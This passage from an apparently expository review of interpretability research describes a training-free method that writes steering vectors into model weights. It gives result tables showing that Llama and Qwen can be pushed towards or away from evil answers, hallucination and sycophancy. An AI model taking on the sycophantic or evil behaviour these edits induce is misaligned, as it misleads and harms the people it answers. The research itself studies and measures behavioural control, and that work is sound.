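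Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data had a large effect, and with equal amounts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. Llama also learned the false facts less well from mixed data. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into an assistant left few or no traces.

This caveat also applies to the experiments on traits. A dataset of only evil answers is narrow in the same way as a dataset of only documents about cakes, so it may produce an unusually clean shift along one direction. An assistant's ordinary empathy or politeness comes from much more varied training, so it may not be a constant shift that a single vector could capture.

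### Writing a vector into the weights

Fine-tuning starts with data and produces a new default. A researcher can also start with a contrastive vector and build the new default directly. The difficulty, which *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out, is that a change to a weight matrix W can reproduce ablation but not a constant push. If the input z is zero, Wz is zero whatever W is. (Some layers have a separate bias term, which could hold the constant.)

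Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, get around this by letting the size of the push depend on the input. A task vector is normally the difference in weights between a fine-tuned model and the original. Perin and colleagues build a substitute without any training. They take the steering vector, scale it to length 1 and call it s, then change the weights so that the new output is

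W′z = Wz + α(q·z)s

The vector q, built from the input directions to which W responds, determines how strongly each input triggers the push. The signs are chosen so that q·z is not negative for the average input in the trait examples. A positive α then pushes towards the trait for that average input, and in the opposite direction for any input with a negative q·z.

The next table compares the edited models with ordinary steering. The models had no instruction to show the trait in the promotion tests, but a system prompt asked for it in the suppression tests.

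| Model and trait | Default | Steering added | Weights edited | Prompted | Steering subtracted | Reverse edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 | 14 | 63 | 95 | 59 | 0.5 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17 | 62 | 99 | 98 | 79 | 2 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 4 | 64 | 95 | 92 | 54 | 15 |
| Qwen, evil | 0 | 9 | 62 | 70 | 13 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11 | 89 | 99.8 | 80 | 39 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 | 90 | 90 | 65 | 11 | 3 |

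The new default moves in the same direction as the steered model, but usually much further. This comparison of strength is unfair because the steering acted at one layer and the edits at between 6 and 17 layers, so Perin and colleagues tested both at layer 16 of Llama over a range of coefficients. For a given loss of general knowledge, the edit still produced more of the trait. They suggest that the advantage comes from intervening in the weights.

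The edit probably works better because its strength varies with the input. Storing the change in the weights can't be the reason, because the formula implies that steering with a coefficient of α(q·z) at the same place and on the same tokens would give exactly the same outputs. If the steering acted only on the answer's tokens, the edit's effect on the prompt could also help. *WAQS* (2026) writes another kind of input-dependent steering into the weights.

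A low trait score after an edit can also mean that the edit damaged the model. *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes an earlier way to turn steering vectors into weight changes. When Perin and colleagues used it to suppress hallucination in Qwen, the hallucination score fell from 80 to 34, but MMLU accuracy fell from 72% to 24%, roughly chance level. Their own edit left accuracy at 70%.

The edits also had the intended effects on other kinds of test, but the effects were smaller. In Llama, 11 of 12 scores moved in the expected direction. On a test of moral judgement, the evil edit lowered the score from 50.1 to 45.7, and its reverse raised it to 55.5. So an edit that makes a model write evil answers to questions chosen to elicit them may change its judgement elsewhere only a little.

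The edits were not specific to their traits either. In Qwen, the reverse hallucination edit cut the evil score from 70 to 0.02, slightly lower than the reverse evil edit did, and the sycophancy score from 65 to 7. Like Izawa and colleagues' removal of attention heads, the edits may only have stopped the model from following a request to play a character. That would lower all three scores.
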